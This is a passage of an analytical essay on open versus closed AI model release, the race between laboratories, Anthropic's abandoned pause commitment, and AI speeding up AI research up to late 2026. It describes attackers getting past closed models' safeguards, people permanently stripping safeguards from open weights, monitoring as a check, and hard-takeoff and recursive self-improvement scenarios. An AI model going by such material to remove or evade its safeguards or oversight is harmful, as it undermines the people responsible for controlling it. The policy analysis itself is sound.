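This partly supports Bill Hibbard's hope that many readers would find the flaws in an open AI. But those flaws must also be fixed. With ordinary software, a patch usually solves the problem completely and reaches most users through automatic updates, so publishing tends to help defenders. Seger and colleagues expected publishing to increasingly favour attackers as AI models became more capable, because flaws in these models are harder to understand and fixes are often partial. They called this conclusion tentative, and it varies by use.

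Defenders of open release also point out that closed models are far from secure. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers got past a model's safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, likewise describes even heavily protected closed models as vulnerable. Some companies let customers retrain closed models through an interface, which can also weaken the safeguards. Thieves might steal the weights too, though nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025.

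Safeguards on a closed model sometimes fail, while a determined person can permanently remove those on an open model. Each attempt to get around a closed model's safeguards gives the developer a chance to notice and then close the account, fix the weakness for all users or withdraw the model. This advantage depends on monitoring, so a poorly monitored closed model may be little safer than an open one.

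### Between closed and open

A developer can share a model without giving it to everyone. Seger and colleagues wanted developers to look for other ways to provide the benefits of openness when a model might be too dangerous to publish. The main forms of access leave developers with different amounts of control.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can do if something goes wrong |
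|---|---|---|
| Product or programming interface | Send requests and receive answers | Block users, repair the model or withdraw it |
| Research interface | Approved researchers can study or retrain the model on the developer's computers | The same, and it can end a project |
| Gated download | Approved groups can run their own copy | Stop approving new groups, but not recover a leaked copy |
| Open weights | Anyone can run, alter and share the model | Publish a new version and hope that people use it |

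Gated downloads are the weakest form of restricted release. Meta limited access to its first LLaMA model in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cited that release as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce. Research interfaces avoid this problem, but the developer decides who gets access and might favor friendly critics. Seger and colleagues therefore suggested that an independent body help choose the researchers.

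Developers can also pay the public to report safety failures. OpenAI received more than 1,500 submissions in an early trial with ChatGPT, though it seems to have learned of few problems its own testers had missed.

Engineers are working on more technical compromises, such as keeping part of a model on the developer's servers or tying it to particular hardware, but these are far from ready. One method lets people use a model while it stays encrypted, but it works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, and gpt-oss-120b has more than a thousand times as many.

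The most practical option at present is to release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Seger and colleagues proposed giving the public access through an interface first and watching how people use it. If the developer has to keep adding safeguards to prevent harm, that is a strong reason not to release the weights, because users could remove those safeguards. But rivals who don't wait may take customers in the meantime. Because of this race problem, Seger and colleagues thought regulation might be needed to make every developer wait.

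Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI recently released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It first let selected security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then offered wider access through an interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI helped write the framework, so this is the company's own favorable account of its conduct. Still, the case shows that a developer competing in open models can accept some delay.

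The framework also sets a stricter standard for open models than for closed ones. Under it, a developer should judge an open model by the most a well-resourced outsider could get it to do, and treat it as dangerous at a lower level of capability. The developer should suspend the release if the model crosses a "red line", and use staged or restricted access if the model falls between safe and that line. Tse and colleagues left out the risk of losing control of an AI because they saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights increases that risk.

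The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes a similar view of the situation today. It accepts that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but calls for stronger models to be tested on the assumption that someone will remove their safeguards. It also says that how well the new defences work against real attackers is uncertain, partly because they are still hard to test reliably.

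## How competition and AI progress turned out, 2016 to 2026

Pressure from rivals also leaves a company less time to build safeguards. The critics of 2015 and 2016 expected openness to increase that pressure, and some of them took seriously the chance of a hard takeoff. The race did become very close, and published research helped rivals join it. But the leading companies now publish little, and they are closer to one another than to the makers of the best open-weight models. Takeoff has so far lasted years, though progress now seems to be speeding up.

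### From Google's transformer to Google's rivals

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, a neural-network design. Most earlier language programs read a text one word after another. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once, so developers can spread the work over many processors and train the model on far more text. Google published the design in full and released code for it, as was normal in the field.

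A year later OpenAI built its first GPT model on that design (the T stands for transformer), then made larger versions, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Other developers learned from the 2020 GPT-3 paper how much the design gained from more data and computing power. Meta used a modified transformer for LLaMA, which it published in February 2023. Later that year the Chinese company DeepSeek largely followed LLaMA's layout in its first general language model. By publishing the transformer paper, Google, the company OpenAI's founders feared most, had helped create serious competitors in the United States and China.

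Google also lost the option to delay releasing a chatbot. By 2021 it had one called LaMDA, which it kept from the public partly because false or offensive answers might damage its reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced a public chatbot of its own about ten weeks later. This resembles the loss of the ability to pause that Bostrom had described, although Google was worried about embarrassment, not catastrophe. Published research had made OpenAI a competitor, but Google hurried in response to ChatGPT, a closed product that OpenAI sold access to without releasing the underlying model.

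If Google had kept the transformer secret, all this could have happened six months or several years later, and it is impossible to know which. But the idea would probably have spread anyway. Academic researchers had already published the idea of attention, on which the design rests, in 2014. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper later left Google, several of them to start AI companies, and they would have taken the idea with them.

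### DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI's later secrecy gives some idea of how much time a leader gains by not publishing. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek released its R1 model for download with an account of its training. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, describes R1 as rivaling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

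A developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If so, a company can lose part of its lead by selling access to its models, even if it publishes nothing.

R1 added to the pressure on OpenAI. Within days of its release, Altman called it impressive and wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is good evidence that an open release made a leading company move faster, as the critics had predicted, but it doesn't show that OpenAI cut back on testing.

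Some analysts think R1 mattered more for the shock it caused than for its usefulness. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, even claimed that no one used it for economically valuable work. They thought this had changed by the summer of 2026, when the Chinese open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

Models that reason at length also seem to have sped up progress across the field. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of AI capability it examined, apparently because of these models. OpenAI developed its reasoning model in secret, while DeepSeek published a method for making one, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration came from openness.

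### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since the best closed models reached the current level of the best open-weight model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported a similar estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute for computer hacking and defence.

| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag of open models |
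|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These figures cover different abilities, so they don't establish that the gap has grown steadily. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. A developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes its model look better than it is. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

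How Kimi K3.1 Pro, the most capable open-weight model of late 2026, compares with its rivals depends heavily on the test. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began selling access to the model on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a difficult programming test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Kimi 55 points on its general index, three fewer than Claude.

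Four days later the gap was 12 points. Artificial Analysis (2026) had replaced several tests in its index, so that private questions or answers now made up 60% of it. Kimi's score fell to 46, while Claude's stayed at 58. Some of the new tests were also harder, so privacy may not explain the whole change. On a test of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%. Among models whose weights people could already download, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 had the highest index scores, at 32 each. Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36.

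Moonshot AI has since put Kimi's weights online. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model took 93 days to match an American closed model, which fits the lower estimates of the lag. But the leaders had also improved, and in November Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65.

Western companies also release large models for download, including Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo. Kimi outscored Ergo on two programming tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

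All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so a closed laboratory may be further ahead than its public products suggest. A model half a year behind the best can still be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### What computing power still prevents

Bill Hibbard expected the need for computing power to limit advanced AI to a few institutions. Epoch AI has estimated how many arithmetic operations developers used to train some well-known models and scored those models on a common capability index.

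| Model | Released | Weights | Training operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek trained a much better model than GPT-4 with about a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had used. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 within six months of its release, with less than a tenth of the computing power. It scored about the same as Grok 4, from Musk's company xAI, with perhaps a ninetieth. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they were far off, the open models would still have taken far less computing power to train.

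Computing power protects a lead for less time than Hibbard thought, because methods improve and a developer that follows others can skip many of their failed experiments. His argument holds better for amateurs working alone. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for the model underlying R1 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, and few individuals could pay that or hire the engineers.

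Model weights that are free to download can still be too large for most people to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, more than a hundred times the working memory of an ordinary laptop. Most people who want to use Kimi will therefore rent access from a company with large enough machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched what frontier models could do a year or less earlier, so this limit is temporary for any given level of ability.

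Scott Alexander's Dr. Amoral can have a powerful AI, but not the newest one, and building a frontier model still takes a well-funded company or a government. Neil Lawrence argued in 2015 that a recipe is little use without a kitchen. He was right about training, but lacking a kitchen has been much less of an obstacle for people who only want to use a trained model.

### The closest rivals are closed

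In 2026, leading AI companies faced their hardest competition from other closed laboratories rather than from developers using their published work, which suggests that openness was not the main cause of the race. Anthropic and OpenAI both released models on 5 February, and Epoch AI scored them less than a point apart. A Google model released two weeks later scored about a point higher. The best open-weight model at the time scored about seven points below all three. In the new Artificial Analysis index that October, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point.

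Bostrom's careful developer needed to pause for six months. By Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026, if a leading company paused for that long, the best open-weight models would end up about two months ahead of it, assuming they kept up their pace without new work from the leader to learn from. Its closed competitors would have passed it within weeks, so withdrawing every open-weight model would barely change how long a leader could pause without losing its lead.

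A defender of Bostrom could argue that openness helped create today's closed rivals, since all of them use the transformer, which was openly published. But they also had money, computers and each other's former employees, and nobody can know how the decade would have gone without the published papers. It is also hard to test Ben Hoffman's complaint that OpenAI made matters worse simply by becoming a strong competitor. ChatGPT clearly made Google move faster, but Meta, DeepMind or a Chinese company might have started a similar rush a year or two later.

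No group of leading laboratories has ever published everything immediately, so we also cannot tell from the record whether openness has a calming effect that offsets some of this, as Gan's model of immediate publication suggests it could.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had made an unusually explicit promise to stop if safety work fell behind. Its first safety policy, from September 2023, set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

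On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Alexander had written much the same about Dr. Amoral ten years earlier. Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It gave up the commitment because it expected that keeping it might do no good, without first having paused and lost ground.

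Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. It will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. The first commitment is close to the 2013 race model with public information, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows.

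Competition was one of several reasons for the change. In a post explaining it, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Studies of biological risk took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. The company also complained that governments had moved slowly, and said that no single company could meet some of the strictest requirements. According to the research organization RAND, it was "currently not possible" to meet one security standard Anthropic might have needed, protection against theft by the most capable states. Anthropic did not mention open-weight models or published research in its explanation.

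An Anthropic executive told *Time* more bluntly that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor repeated the remark and added that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, had warned Musk about open-sourcing AI in 2016. By 2026, DeepMind's ability to slow down depended mostly on rivals that, like DeepMind, didn't open-source their best work.

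The policy's earlier history fits the idea of a race to the bottom less well. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones. Anthropic later developed stronger filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, put them into use in May 2025, and found the cost reasonable. Close competition did not stop the leading companies from adding protections they could afford. In 2026, Anthropic was worried about later protections that might be very expensive or might require it to stop.

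Critics took the change as proof that such promises are worth little. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Bostrom's objection to reversible openness applies here too, because Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to change the policy, after consulting a trust that helps govern the company. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

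Fear of careless rivals is also hard to separate from fear of losing business. A company would have dropped the promise if it sincerely believed its pause would make the world less safe, or if it mainly wanted to keep its customers. Anthropic's reasons are public, but they can't show which concern it would have put first if the two had conflicted.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In Alexander's example of a hard takeoff, a machine goes from cow-level intelligence to building a ring around the sun in a month, and it also proves the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

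AI has now passed the mathematical half of that test. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). A computer can check every step. Alpöge guided the approach at first, and Claude did much of the work near the end.

By Alexander's own description, this was not a hard takeoff, because it took far longer than a month. Nearly eight years separate GPT-2, which wrote about fires burning under water, from the proof. AI would have had to improve about ninety times as fast to cover that distance in a month. During those years, hundreds of millions of people used GPT-2's successors, governments wrote laws about them, and companies released a new model every few months.

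AI progressed much faster at the end of this period than at the start. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The Riemann hypothesis was settled sixteen months later. Someone who had judged AI by its mathematical ability in early 2025 could have been badly surprised.

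Alexander also assumed that an AI moves up a single scale, from cow to human and beyond. Real models have improved unevenly. Two months before the proof, the best score on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture was 80%, up from 28% ten months earlier. An AI can therefore be superhuman in one field while people still have time to react to its effects elsewhere. That helps only if AI first becomes superhuman in a fairly harmless field, and AI research might not be one.

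### AI that speeds up AI research

The remaining case for a hard takeoff is that AI will improve itself, with each model helping to build the next one faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect inside a leading company. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on the study. It examined internal results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

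It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

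A doubling is far less than the ninetyfold speed in Alexander's example, but some readers are alarmed that it might compound. Suppose the speed doubled over the past year, and each further doubling takes the same amount of progress as the last. The next doubling would then take six months, the one after that three, and all future doublings together would fit into a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

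That calculation fails if each doubling needs more progress than the one before, which is common in research as easier ideas run out, or if experiments can't run fast enough to keep up with the AI that designs them. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this as a sign that AI able to improve itself fully might be less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. One year of faster progress at one company could be either a brief surge or the start of a runaway process.

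Gradual progress since 2016 therefore weakens the case for a hard takeoff but does not refute it. Hibbard was right that AI would not leap from animal to superhuman intelligence overnight on the computers of the time. But the most dangerous scenario was always what might happen once AI can do AI research, which it is only beginning to do.

Outsiders can't easily check how far it has gone. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A critic of openness in 2016 would have approved of that reason, but it means the public has to trust METR on the most important findings.

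Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for stronger protections at the point where AI doubles the speed of progress. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed an early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the main threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Under the February version of the policy, a highly capable model could require Anthropic to delay if the company was clearly ahead of everyone else. Anthropic would have struggled to show a clear lead in late October, when a closed competitor was one point behind it.
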